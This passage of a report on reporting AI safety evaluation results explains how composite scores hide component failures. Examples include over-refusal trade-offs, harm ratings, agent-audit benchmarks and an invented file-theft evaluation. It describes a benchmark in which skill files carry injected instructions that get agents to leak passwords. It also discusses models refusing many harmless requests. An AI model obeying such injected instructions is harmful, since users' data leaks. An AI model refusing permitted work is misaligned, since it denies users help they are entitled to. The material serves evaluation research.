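Counting the errors separately makes the choice clearer. Over a million such requests, B would refuse about 99,900 more harmless requests than A and comply with 160 fewer harmful ones. That is about 624 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented. This is probably a good trade if the harmful answers help people make weapons, but a terrible one if they are crude jokes. More test data can't determine whether the trade is worthwhile, but a report can at least state the ratio.

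### How far a strength can offset a weakness

The table shows the scores under several rules for A, B and a third system, C, which refuses every request. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered | 98 | 88 | 0 |
| Harmful requests refused | 80 | 96 | 100 |
| Mean, 80% weight on harmless requests | 94.4 | 89.6 | 20 |
| Mean, equal weights | 89 | 92 | 50 |
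| Mean, 20% weight on harmless requests | 83.6 | 94.4 | 80 |
| Product | 78.4 | 84.5 | 0 |
| Minimum | 80 | 88 | 0 |
| Veto below 95% of harmful requests refused, then harmless requests answered | excluded | 88 | 0 |

A weighted mean lets any strength offset any weakness at a constant rate. With equal weights, a ten-point gain in answering harmless requests cancels a ten-point drop in refusing harmful ones, whether refusals fall from 96% to 86% or from 10% to zero. C, a useless system, can therefore score 80 when the weights favour safety.

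When component scores are multiplied, a high score does less to offset a low one. If two components score 90% and 10%, a one-point gain on the weaker one adds 0.9 points to the product, while the same gain on the stronger one adds 0.1. If either component scores zero, the product is zero regardless of the other score.

When the combined score is the minimum of the component scores, strong results cannot offset a weak one. The minimum suits cases where an attacker will look for the weakest point, but it does not reflect improvements in the other components. It is also biased downward, and the bias grows with the number of components. Suppose a system handles 95% of prompts correctly in each of 12 hazard categories, and an evaluator tests 100 prompts per category. Because measured scores vary by chance, the lowest of the 12 will average about 91%, so the system will look worse than it is in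 any category.

A veto rule sets a minimum score for one component and excludes any system that falls below it, however well it scores on the others. The other components determine how the remaining systems compare. System C in the table passes the veto, so a veto on safety needs a separate measure of usefulness.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives an invented example of why a veto can be better than an average. A law firm wants an AI system to draft research memos, which a lawyer then reviews. The firm will accept serious defects in up to 3% of the reviewed memos. In a test with 200 requests of each kind, one memo about termination clauses is still defective after review, and so are 18 memos about notice periods. If nine in ten of the firm's requests concerned termination clauses, the weighted defect rate would be

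0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.35%

This is well below 3%, but the system is unfit for questions about notice periods. Reynolds judges each kind of request separately and adds a veto. If even one citation in a reviewed memo doesn't lead to a source, the firm can't approve that use, however good the work is elsewhere. The memos about notice periods still contain two such citations, so they fail on both grounds.

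This kind of veto becomes stricter as the test grows. If 0.5% of memos contain a dead citation, the system has a 37% chance of passing a test with 200 memos and less than a 1% chance with 1,000. A developer under a "no failures" rule has good reason to prefer a small test, so the rule should also specify the number of trials.

### Experts who disagreed about harm

A single harm rating is also a composite, but each rater decides privately how to weight its parts. Li and colleagues asked three PhD candidates with relevant expertise to rate answers to 173 high-risk science questions, giving each answer one harm score from 1 to 5. The raters often disagreed. Li and colleagues think they gave different weights to how usable an answer was and how much damage it could do. Some answers describe a procedure in detail but could do little damage, while others concern something catastrophic but contain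 nothing a person could use.

The team therefore had the experts rate two components separately, each from 1 to 4. Executability is how completely and correctly an answer explains what to do. Net-new risk is how much dangerous knowledge the answer adds to what a person could find and piece together from public sources. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters that is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

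| Rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Single harm score | 0.568 |
| Executability | 0.811 |
| Net-new risk | 0.768 |
| The two recombined | 0.832 |

Li and colleagues recombine the parts with the formula

harm score = severity × answered × (executability + net-new risk) / 8

Severity runs from 1 to 5 and describes the question rather than the answer. "Answered" is 0 if the system refuses and 1 if it doesn't. The formula therefore combines its inputs in three different ways: a refusal sets the score to zero regardless of the other inputs, severity multiplies the score, and the two experts' ratings are added together.

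The figure of 0.832 probably makes the formula look more reliable than it is. A panel of three language models set nearly all the severity levels, so every expert's score for a given question includes the same severity. Scores that share a factor will agree more, even if the experts' own ratings don't. The agreement on executability and net-new risk doesn't have this problem and is better evidence for splitting the rating.

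Adding the two ratings also hides the experts' original disagreement. Complete instructions for something anyone can look up (rated 4 and 1) and a new and dangerous idea that nobody could carry out (1 and 4) both score 5, although these are the cases that divided the experts. An answer rated 3 and 2 also scores 5. Another developer could reasonably multiply the ratings instead, which would give the first two cases 4 out of 16 and the third 6.

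The lowest ratings also contribute to the score. An answer rated 1 on both components scores 1.25 if the question has severity 5, while the worst possible answer to a question of severity 1 scores only 1.

Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong, so agreement alone doesn't validate the score. Li and colleagues also built an automated version and report that its agreement with the experts is 90% higher than the strongest rival's (0.774 against 0.407 on a scale similar to alpha). However, they calculated the experts' score by applying their own formula to the experts' ratings, and the rivals were not designed to reproduce that formula.

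A more convincing test used altered answers to 200 harmful questions. When the team changed critical values so that a procedure would no longer work, the automated score fell by 27%. When they left the content alone and added safety warnings, it fell by only 4%. The score from StrongREJECT, an older method, fell by 54% with the same warnings, although the answers were just as harmful.

### The safest total and the second most harmful answers

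Looking at the components separately can change which system looks safest. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest mean harm score of all 31 systems in *SciHazard*, but it also refused the most questions. On the questions it answered, its mean harm score was the second highest.

| | Hazardous questions refused | Mean harm score, all questions | Mean harm score, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 0.597 | 3.372 |
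| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 1.440 | 1.783 |
| o3 Deep Research | 45.0% | 1.601 | 2.931 |

The score for all questions is roughly the share answered multiplied by the mean score for answered questions. GPT-5.4 answers most hazardous questions, but its answers are much less harmful than o3's. Which system is safer depends on how often o3 still refuses when someone tries to get around its refusals. If o3's refusal rate fell below about 57% and its additional answers were as harmful as its current ones, its score for all questions would be worse than GPT-5.4's.

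That is roughly what happened with o3 Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Its total was 168% higher than o3's, yet its average answer was less harmful. It refused less often than o3, which accounts for the whole increase. A developer who saw only the total might have blamed the web searches for supplying dangerous material and tried to filter them.

The scores for answered questions also need some caution, because each system's refusals determined which questions counted towards its score. If o3 refused the mild questions and answered the severe ones, its answers would score higher for that reason alone. A fair comparison would use only the questions that both systems answered.

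Publishing component results also lets readers check the total. Gemini Deep Research refused 63.1% of the hazardous questions and averaged 3.010 on the rest, which should give about 1.11 overall. The published total is 1.856, so one of the three figures must be wrong. If the total is wrong, the average harm score of deep research agents was 25% higher than that of standard language models, rather than the 32% Li and colleagues report. Some scores for answered questions are also slightly higher than the formula allows, given the average ratings printed beside them. The large differences between systems are therefore more reliable than the exact values.

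### When one file dominates the pool

Pooling gives the most influence to whichever part of the data contributes the most items. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for auditing AI agents. In one test, a method must find capabilities, such as tools and permissions, that an agent has but does not need. The data are 1,187 agent configurations from six sources.

The test uses the F1 score, which is already a composite. It combines precision (the share of flagged capabilities that really are unnecessary) with recall (the share of unnecessary capabilities that the method flags):

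F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Flagging every capability gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 43%. The F1 score is 0.601, which is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary mean, 0.715. A method that does no auditing still gets a respectable score, and that score would be higher where unnecessary capabilities were more common.

The table gives F1 for flagging everything, for a keyword rule that looks for excess functions, and for a language model acting as judge.

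| Source | Flag everything | Keyword rule | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | 0.388 | 0.451 | 0.518 |
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.514 | 0.362 |
| mcp | 0.654 | 0.632 | 0.744 |
| injecagent | 0.750 | 0.957 | 0.990 |
| sweagent | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.467 |
| synthetic | 0.763 | 0.539 | 0.972 |
| All sources pooled | 0.601 | 0.642 | 0.695 |

The pooled score gives each capability equal weight, so configurations with more capabilities count for more. One server in the mcp source has 622 capabilities and counts about as much as 62 configurations with ten capabilities each. The judge gave no usable verdict on that server, and the judge's scores exclude it. Zhao and colleagues warn that, in the mcp source, the lead over flagging everything depends on one large server, and they treat the results by source as the main ones.

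Scores on injecagent are high for a different reason. Its files always list the agent's one necessary capability first. A rule that flags everything except the first item, without reading any names, finds all 510 unnecessary capabilities with no errors. A score on this source therefore reflects how its builders arranged the files and may not measure auditing skill at all. The same rule isn't perfect on any other source, so a pooled score would have hidden the flaw.

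Zhao and colleagues regard only crewai and n8n as evidence about the methods themselves. Averaged over those two sources, the keyword rule scores 0.48 and the judge 0.44, which reverses the pooled ranking. The uncertainty on both sources is wide enough that chance could explain the reversal. But the judge's pooled lead is no reason to prefer the judge either, since much of that lead comes from sources where a high score could reflect either good auditing or a quirk in the data.

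### A steady average over changing items

An average can also stay the same while the scores of individual items change. Reynolds constructs three cases, each with 100 test items scored before and after some change to the system or its conditions, and the mean stays the same in all three.

| | What happens to the items | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
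| Case 1 | No item changes | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 50 items gain 0.20 and 50 lose 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Case 3 | No item changes, but ten have an expected loss of 0.80 throughout | 0 | 0 |

If the items are harmful requests, case 2 could be an update that makes a model refuse requests for insults more often and questions about weapons less often. A report that gave only the average refusal rate would show no change. The last column reveals case 2, but it can't distinguish case 1 from case 3, where a serious failure was there from the start. To find case 3, readers also need the absolute results for the worst items.

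Something similar to Case 2 occurs in real data. Reynolds cites an experiment in which other researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median change in the average score was under 0.7 percentage points. The median change in single items was 6.8 points, about ten times as large. Many of the pairings share models or questions, so they provide much less evidence than 32 independent experiments would.

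Some of that movement could be noise. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each item in both conditions, and an evaluator runs each item ten times per condition. The measured score for each item will still move up or down by about 10 points on average. An evaluator should therefore run the original condition twice to see how much the item scores move by chance.

Selecting the items whose scores fell most makes the problem worse, because the largest measured falls tend to be on the items whose scores chance lowered most. Reynolds recommends splitting the runs in half, using one half to select the worst items and the other to measure how far they fell. None of this is possible if the developer has kept only the average, so Reynolds asks developers to keep item-level results, under restricted access if the items are sensitive.

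### Attacks on agents that finish the job

A single rate can mix an agent's safety with its competence. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and files that extend what an agent can do. The user asks for something harmless, but the skill or the files around it contain an attack, such as an instruction to copy a password into the final report. The benchmark has 155 cases in six risk domains, and a program checks the agent's output for evidence that the attack worked.

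OpenAI's Codex agent running MiniMax-M2.7 and Anthropic's Claude Code running GLM-5.1 had the same headline score in the study, with attacks succeeding in 52 of 155 cases (33.5%) against each.

| | Codex with MiniMax-M2.7 | Claude Code with GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, all cases | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Misleading context | 56.0% | 36.0% |
| Exceeding authority | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Compromised software tools | 19.2% | 19.2% |
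| Corrupted or leaked output | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| Lasting changes and memory | 57.7% | 38.5% |
| Poisoned knowledge and dependencies | 15.4% | 19.2% |
| User's task completed | 17.4% | 37.4% |

Based on these figures, a company worried about leaks would prefer the first system, and one worried about lasting changes would prefer the second. Each domain has only 25 to 27 cases, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The gap in completed tasks is much less likely to be due to chance. An agent that rarely finishes its work may also rarely reach the file that contains the attack, so it can seem cautious when it is only incompetent.

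The attack rate among completed tasks helps to distinguish agents that have the same overall attack rate. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, and attacks succeed in 24 of each agent's tasks. The first agent completes 80 tasks, including all 24 in which attacks succeeded. The second completes 20, including 12 in which attacks succeeded. The overall rate is 24% for both, but for someone who uses only completed work, the rate is 30% with the first agent and 60% with the second.

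The usual totals don't show how often attacks succeed when the agent also completes the user's task. With Codex running GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded in 44.5% of cases and the agent completed 38.7% of its tasks. From those two figures alone, the attack success rate among completed tasks could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Jin and colleagues therefore looked at completed tasks on a subset of 60 cases. The same system completed 50.0% of the tasks when there was no attack and 31.7% when there was. Attacks also succeeded in some runs that fully completed the user's task. These successes are especially worrying because a user who gets the report they asked for has little reason to search it for a leaked password.

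The rate among completed tasks shouldn't replace the overall rate, because an attack that destroys a user's files does harm whether or not the agent finishes its task. Agents also complete different tasks, and a weak agent may complete only the easy ones. Comparing two agents on their completed tasks therefore has the same flaw as comparing o3 and GPT-5.4 on the questions each one answered.

### The case for a composite

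A composite score still has advantages. A developer must either release a model or hold it back, so someone has to turn a table of 12 results into one decision. If the report gives no rule for doing this, the people deciding will weigh the results privately, as the experts in *SciHazard* did when they disagreed about harm. The weights in a published formula may be debatable, but outsiders can see them and object.

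Reporting many separate results also makes selective quotation easier. Even if a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, there is about a 26% chance that it will look significantly safer in at least one of 12 independent hazard categories, and the developer can put that category in the press release. Committing to a composite score before the test prevents this, but choosing one afterwards does not, because the developer can pick favourable weights as easily as a favourable category.

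Pooling also reduces noise. With 100 prompts in each of 12 categories and a true failure rate of 5%, the 95% interval extends about 4.3 points either side of the estimate for one category, and about 1.2 points for all 1,200 prompts. If an update raises the failure rate from 5% to 7% in every category, the pooled score will rise by about two standard errors, but the change in any single category will be too small to distinguish from noise.

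But if the update raises the rate from 5% to 15% in one category and leaves the others alone, the pooled rate rises only to 5.8%, an increase of less than one standard error. The increase in the affected category is about 2.4 standard errors. After allowing for 12 comparisons, that is reason to run more prompts in the category but doesn't prove that the rate has changed. Separate scores are better than a pooled score at detecting a large change in one category, which is the form dangerous failures often take, though they are worse at detecting a small change in every category.

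The overall grade in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, can hide a high failure rate in one category. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covered 12 categories of hazard and graded each chatbot from "Poor" to "Excellent". A chatbot earned at least "Very Good" if it gave fewer than half as many unacceptable answers as a reference system. Suppose the categories are equally large and the reference system fails 2% of the time in each. A chatbot that never fails in 11 categories and fails 11% of the time in the twelfth would have an overall failure rate of 0.9%. It would earn "Very Good" despite failing more than five times as often as the reference system in the twelfth category.

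Whether that grade is misleading depends on the twelfth category. Many buyers might accept the grade if the category is defamation, but few would if it is advice on weapons. The grade's designers could account for this and still keep it easy to read by capping the overall grade whenever a chatbot does badly in one of the most serious categories.

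## How can a report show both the parts and the total?

A report should let readers trace a headline score back to the counts behind it. To do this, it must give the component results, their uncertainty and the rule for combining them into the total. Existing formats usually include only some of these.

### NIST's measurement trees

NIST tried to keep every level of a result visible in its ARIA pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven AI applications, which did harmless tasks in place of riskier ones. For instance, a chatbot that discussed television series without giving away the plot stood in for systems that must protect private or dangerous information. NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts, with red teamers who tried to make them break their rules, and with people who used them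 normally. Annotators labelled the conversations, and the human testers answered questionnaires.

NIST arranged the results in measurement trees, with scores for single questions at the bottom and one overall score at the top. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. The table shows the top two levels of the three example trees that NIST (2025) published. Each column covers a different application doing a different task, so NIST warns against comparing the columns.

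| | Trip planner | Television chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Normal use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

In all three trees, the overall score equals the highest score on the level below, so good results in one kind of test can't hide bad results in another. But the meal planner's total of 6.30 comes entirely from a test with eight scripted prompts, and its red-teaming score could rise from 3.39 to 6.30 without changing that total. A reader who saw only the total wouldn't know that the application did much better with real people, including those trying to break it.

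At the lower levels of the trees, NIST appears to average the annotators' scores for each kind of test, take the median of the questionnaire scores, and then average the two results. For normal use of the television chatbot, the five questionnaire items scored 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, so the median is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. If NIST had used the mean, the score for normal use would have been 3.46 instead of 4.29, and the overall score would have been 3.55, the score for red teaming. The choice between median and mean therefore affects both the overall score and the kind of test that determines it, which readers can work out only because NIST published the whole tree.

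The full tree also shows which items may be unreliable. One of the annotators' items about content scored 4.69 in red teaming for all three applications, and between 7.41 and 7.42 in normal use. A trip planner, a television chatbot and a meal planner are unlikely to carry such nearly identical risks. Two annotators made only 65 annotations in this category during the whole pilot, so the scores may reflect the scoring method more than the applications.

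NIST's trees don't yet include uncertainty, but NIST is working on ways to carry it from one level to the next. Some of that uncertainty comes from the annotators, who answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases (15%) when judging whether an application had violated one of its rules.

### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, address a different problem, which is that people often quote a score without saying exactly what it measures. Their online tool traces each score through up to five levels. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes

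MATH family → Artificial Analysis composite → MATH-500 benchmark → advanced maths subset → accuracy

The reader can now see that the figure covers one subset of one version of the test. The tool attaches warnings to this exact path, covering missing test settings, incomplete documentation, who reported the result, and whether other reports of the same score disagree. It has separate views for researchers and policy readers.

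Reuel and colleagues used the tool to check about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Results without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Documentation fields completed for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Metrics reported by several organisations whose scores differed by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

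The basic settings include the sampling temperature, the output length limit and the prompt template. Developers documented their own results worst. When a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the developers' records included none of these settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside parties.

These figures probably make the documentation look somewhat worse than it is, because they cover only what reached a shared database in structured form. A developer may have given the temperature in a PDF that nobody transcribed. The audit also covers benchmarks of every kind, not only safety tests. The 51.9% comes from the small minority of results with more than one source, and evaluators may be more likely to repeat a test whose result they doubt. Still, if only 1.8% of the pairs have a second source, readers usually have no independent result to compare with the first.

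An Evaluation Card helps readers find a score more than it helps them understand a total. Its five levels don't distinguish stages of an attack from parallel topics, and the path from a composite score down to one benchmark doesn't show that benchmark's weight. The tool fills in most fields automatically from existing records, so evaluators don't need to complete another form. EvalEval, the coalition behind it, asks contributors to add details of each run, such as the temperature and, for agents, the evaluation plan and limits.

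### Profiles with vetoes

Some researchers prefer not to publish a total. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Evaluators score each benchmark by its own method, then convert the result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent), with a bootstrap confidence interval. If no suitable test exists for a dimension, they mark it "not applicable" instead of giving it a zero.

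Three vetoes override the normal bands:

- If an agent takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20% or more, its safety band is 0.
- If its score for confirmation-gating (roughly, waiting for a person's approval when it should) is below 80%, its oversight band can't be higher than 1.
- If contamination, meaning that the model has already seen test material, reaches 40%, the affected benchmark doesn't count and its topic becomes "not applicable".

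The third veto is risky because a reader may take "not applicable" to mean that a topic doesn't matter for this system, when the test itself failed. A separate label such as "test invalid" would avoid this. The report also needs to show the interval alongside the sharp limits. An agent that takes unsafe actions in 9 of 50 trials has a rate of 18% and doesn't trigger the first veto, but its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 31%.

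Raza and colleagues allow a total when a decision needs one. The evaluator must declare the weights before scoring, justify them for the intended use and keep them with the evidence. The framework sets no default weights because the right ones depend on the use. This is a sensible compromise, though nobody has yet validated the framework in practice.

Gringras's study of scaffolds gives a statistical reason to be wary of a total. Gringras estimated how reliably a composite of four safety benchmarks separates models, using a coefficient called G. G runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variation in composite scores that comes from lasting differences between models rather than from the particular tests and conditions. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the composite could be worthless or very good at separating models. Gringras concludes that nobody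 should use it alone to decide whether to deploy a model.

Adding a few more benchmarks would probably not fix this. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, the composite would need about 48 similar benchmarks to reach a G of 0.8. This estimate assumes that the choice of benchmarks is the only source of noise and that 0.251 is the true value.

Gringras argues for testing safety in each configuration. Four benchmarks and four ways of running the model produce 16 results for one model and 96 for the six in the study. Few people will read all 96, and those who do can easily find one that supports what they already thought. The detail has to be available, but a report must also state which result answers the question and why.

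### Where system cards lose the thread

Developers publish most of their own safety results in system cards (also called model cards or model reports), which they release with new models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities and describes several ways these cards leave readers unable to interpret a score.

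Changing a test without fully documenting the change makes the results hard to interpret. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, into open-ended ones. It had good reason to, since this made the test harder and more realistic. But the new scores aren't comparable with published scores on the original, and outsiders can't follow the change unless the system card explains it. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card describes a controlled trial of how much the model helps people acquire and plan biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consider such trials valuable, but less so if outsiders can't examine the methods.

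Cards can also report results only for a model with its safeguards on. A low score may then come from frequent refusals, as o3's low harm score did in *SciHazard*. Such a score may rise sharply if someone finds a way around the refusals. Readers need the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions, preferably along with results from a separate test with the safeguards off.

The last step, from many test results to one judgement about risk, is often the hardest to trace. A card may list ten benchmarks and then conclude that the model doesn't cross the developer's threshold. If the card doesn't state which results would have led to the opposite conclusion, the reader can't tell whether the benchmarks influenced the decision, even if every result has a confidence interval.

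STREAM therefore requires a card to state, for each test, what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The card should then connect its overall conclusion to the evidence, give the conditions that would prove that conclusion wrong, and say whether the developer set them in advance. It should also describe notable disagreements about the results and how much time the evaluators had to interpret them before release, because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, in-house and outside evaluators often work to aggressive commercial schedules, which makes errors more likely.

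STREAM calls for a card to report the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty in the scores, representative statistics such as the mean and maximum, and results under alternative conditions. The card should also state which safeguards were active and whether human graders agreed with one another. A three-page template keeps the extra work manageable. A card could still meet the whole standard with a poor test, because STREAM covers only the reporting.

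### Duties and advice

Most rules about reporting are voluntary. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which legally requires documentation and model evaluation, with further requirements for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers of those models can use the EU code of practice to meet their obligations. They don't have to sign it, but those who don't must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

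According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result comes from what the evaluator meant to test and not from, say, a faulty grader. It has external validity if the result carries over to conditions outside the test. Evaluators can't demonstrate any of these with a percentage alone, so they need to keep detailed records. But none of the three requirements by itself obliges a provider to publish component results.

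NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, voluntary US draft guidance released in January 2026. The draft advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes it. The draft also recommends qualifying any claims evaluators make from their results and describes publishing transcripts of the model's runs as an emerging practice.

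The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further. Two agents can both succeed 70% of the time even if one fails the same 30% of tasks in every run and the other fails different tasks each time. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how much results vary between runs of each task, along with separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety. In their tests of 14 models, released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

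Their study also shows that component scores can be more fragile than the total. Some tasks in tau-bench, a customer service benchmark, had wrong answer keys. An agent that solved such a task and was confident in its answer was marked wrong, so it looked overconfident. When the team removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores improved for almost all the agents. These errors distorted predictability more than accuracy, so component scores need at least as much checking as the total.

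In its guide, the international network NAAIMES advises evaluators to identify the sub-components of what they are testing and to measure them separately, or at least without confusing them with the main skill. It also advises evaluators who adjust a test repeatedly to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

ISED's post on what evaluators should share recommends reporting the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It doesn't call for component results, so an evaluator could follow all of its advice and still publish a single percentage for a five-stage attack.

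ISED also suggests that when two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think either is better. If both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison may still show that one is better, so a report that compares models should include the interval for the difference between them.

### An entry for an invented evaluation

The following entry reports an invented test in which an AI agent tries to steal a protected file from a company's network. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if the agent's success rate may be above 20%.

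| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline | The agent stole the file in 28 of 200 runs (14%; 95% interval 5% to 23%), starting outside undefended networks. This doesn't rule out a rate above 20%. |
| Estimand | Success rate per run across company networks similar to the 40 in the test |
| Boundary | Starts outside the network without a password and ends when the file leaves it. 40 simulated networks with five runs on each, 50 million tokens per run, standard hacking tools, no defenders, and the model's refusal safeguards off. |
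| Rule for success | The file leaves the network by any route. Exploiting a fault in the simulator counts as a failure. |
| Combination rule | Direct count of successful runs, with no multiplication of stage rates |
| Decision rule, fixed before the test | The agent is below the threshold only if the whole interval is below 20%. |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer paid for the test but could not change the entry. |

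The headline includes the starting point, the lack of defenders and the conclusion, because many people will copy only that line. The estimand is what NIST calls generalized accuracy, so the interval has to account for how the result could change with a different choice of networks. The next table shows where runs failed.

| Stage | Runs that passed | Rate | Networks with at least one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
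| Gets into the network | 80 of 200 | 40% | 22 |
| Takes control of the file server | 32 of 80 | 40% | 8 |
| Copies the file out | 24 of 32 | 75% | 6 |
| Alternative route: copies the file from a backup | 4 of 200 | 2% | 3 |
| Total | 28 of 200 | 14% | 9 |

Readers can check the total by multiplying the three stage rates (40% × 40% × 75% = 12%) and adding the 2% from the alternative route. Publishing only the product would have left out the four thefts by that route. The last column shows how little evidence there is for the later stages. The 75% rate comes from 32 runs on only eight networks.

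The interval of 5% to 23% comes from the variation between the 40 networks. The agent never stole the file on 31 of them and stole it every time on two. Treating all 200 runs as independent would have given an interval of 9% to 19%, and the developer would have wrongly concluded that the agent was below the threshold.

The third table reports the results under other choices, each with its own interval.

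| Choice | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 28 of 200 runs | 14% | 5% to 23% |
| Limit of 10 million tokens | 12 of 200 runs | 6% | 1% to 11% |
| Exploiting the simulator counts as success | 34 of 200 runs | 17% | 8% to 26% |
| Start inside the network (separate runs) | 62 of 200 runs | 31% | 19% to 43% |
| At least one success in five runs | 9 of 40 networks | 22.5% | 12% to 38% |

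These rows measure different things, so the entry doesn't average them. The last two matter most for the decision. If stolen passwords are cheap, 31% is a better guide to the threat than 14%. If an attacker can try five times, the best estimate is already above 20%.

The entry ends with the evidence that would change its conclusion:

- **More networks.** If the success rate and the variation between networks stayed the same, a test with about 95 networks would bring the upper limit below 20%. More runs on the same 40 networks wouldn't help, because even an unlimited number would leave the upper limit at about 23%.
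- **A different threshold.** If the developer meant the 20% to apply to an attacker who can make several attempts, it should act on the 22.5%.
- **Better elicitation.** If a skilled tester got the same agent to steal the file from several networks where it had failed all five runs, the main result would be too low.
- **Defenders.** If the agent rarely succeeded in a new test against active defenders, the developer could argue for a lower estimate, but only for organisations with similar defences.

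Three tables are manageable for one result because most readers can stop after the headline. The rest is for people who have to rely on the result or want to challenge it. Reuel and colleagues similarly offer separate views for researchers and policy readers, which they developed using interviews with practitioners. Interviews can reveal what people want from a report, but finding out whether it helps them make better decisions would take an experiment in which some readers get only the total and others also get the breakdown.

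Three tables also give a developer more numbers to choose from. The developer could advertise the 6% from the smaller token limit, and a critic could quote the 31%. The entry can't prevent this, but it identifies the main result and includes a decision rule the evaluator fixed before the test, so anyone who quotes another row has to explain why its boundary is more relevant.

This requires only modest extra work, because most of the figures come from the same 200 runs. The evaluator needs logs that record when each run passed each stage and how many tokens it had used by then. Only the test that starts inside the network requires new runs, and it doubles the total number of runs. ISED suggests that the amount of disclosure should be proportional to a system's potential impact, so a low-risk system might not need that test.

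### What to leave out of the public version

Detailed results can help attackers. The stage table shows that the agent usually copies the file out once it controls the server, but fails to get into the network in 60% of runs. A criminal could conclude that they should spend their money on a stolen password and leave the rest to the agent. In a biological evaluation, a similar table could show which steps need a human expert.

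ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the result. Trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more sensitive information under controls, and the developer may need to know about every vulnerability to fix it. In the invented evaluation, the public could see the headline, the boundary and the total with its interval. A government institute could also receive the stage counts, and the developer could receive the complete logs, including how the agent broke into each network.

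Counts are usually much less dangerous than methods, because a reader can't learn how to get in from "80 of 200 runs got in". An evaluator who withholds a stage table should be able to name the decision that the table would help an attacker make. If only one stage is a concern, merging it with the next may be enough. The first two stages would become "takes control of the file server, 32 of 200 runs", which still shows that most failures happen before the agent reaches the file.

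McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, the details that are too dangerous to publish, and printing a statement from that party in the system card. The statement is useful only if it is specific. "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean that someone read a summary, but from "we recalculated the total and its interval from the logs of all 200 runs", the reader knows which numbers to trust. The third party should also state whether it agrees with the conclusion, because the judgement can be bad even if the numbers are correct.

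Publishing test questions can ruin a test even when the questions are harmless. Developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and high scores then show little about how a model handles new questions. ISED recommends keeping at least some of the data private, and probably a large share, since a developer could use the published part to generate similar training questions. This conflicts with the advice to publish item-level results and transcripts, which can reveal the questions. An evaluator can publish item-level results with code numbers in place of the questions, so that readers can still recalculate the intervals and see whether two models failed the same items.

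A benchmark can keep its questions private and still report useful component results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions from the company Scale AI and NIST's AI centre about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale withholds the questions so that models can't learn them. It tested roughly 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. It also found that models usually answered a question even when they had recognised that it might be dangerous. A developer couldn't learn this from the accuracy figure alone but needs to know it, because teaching a model to recognise more dangerous questions will do little good if it answers them anyway.
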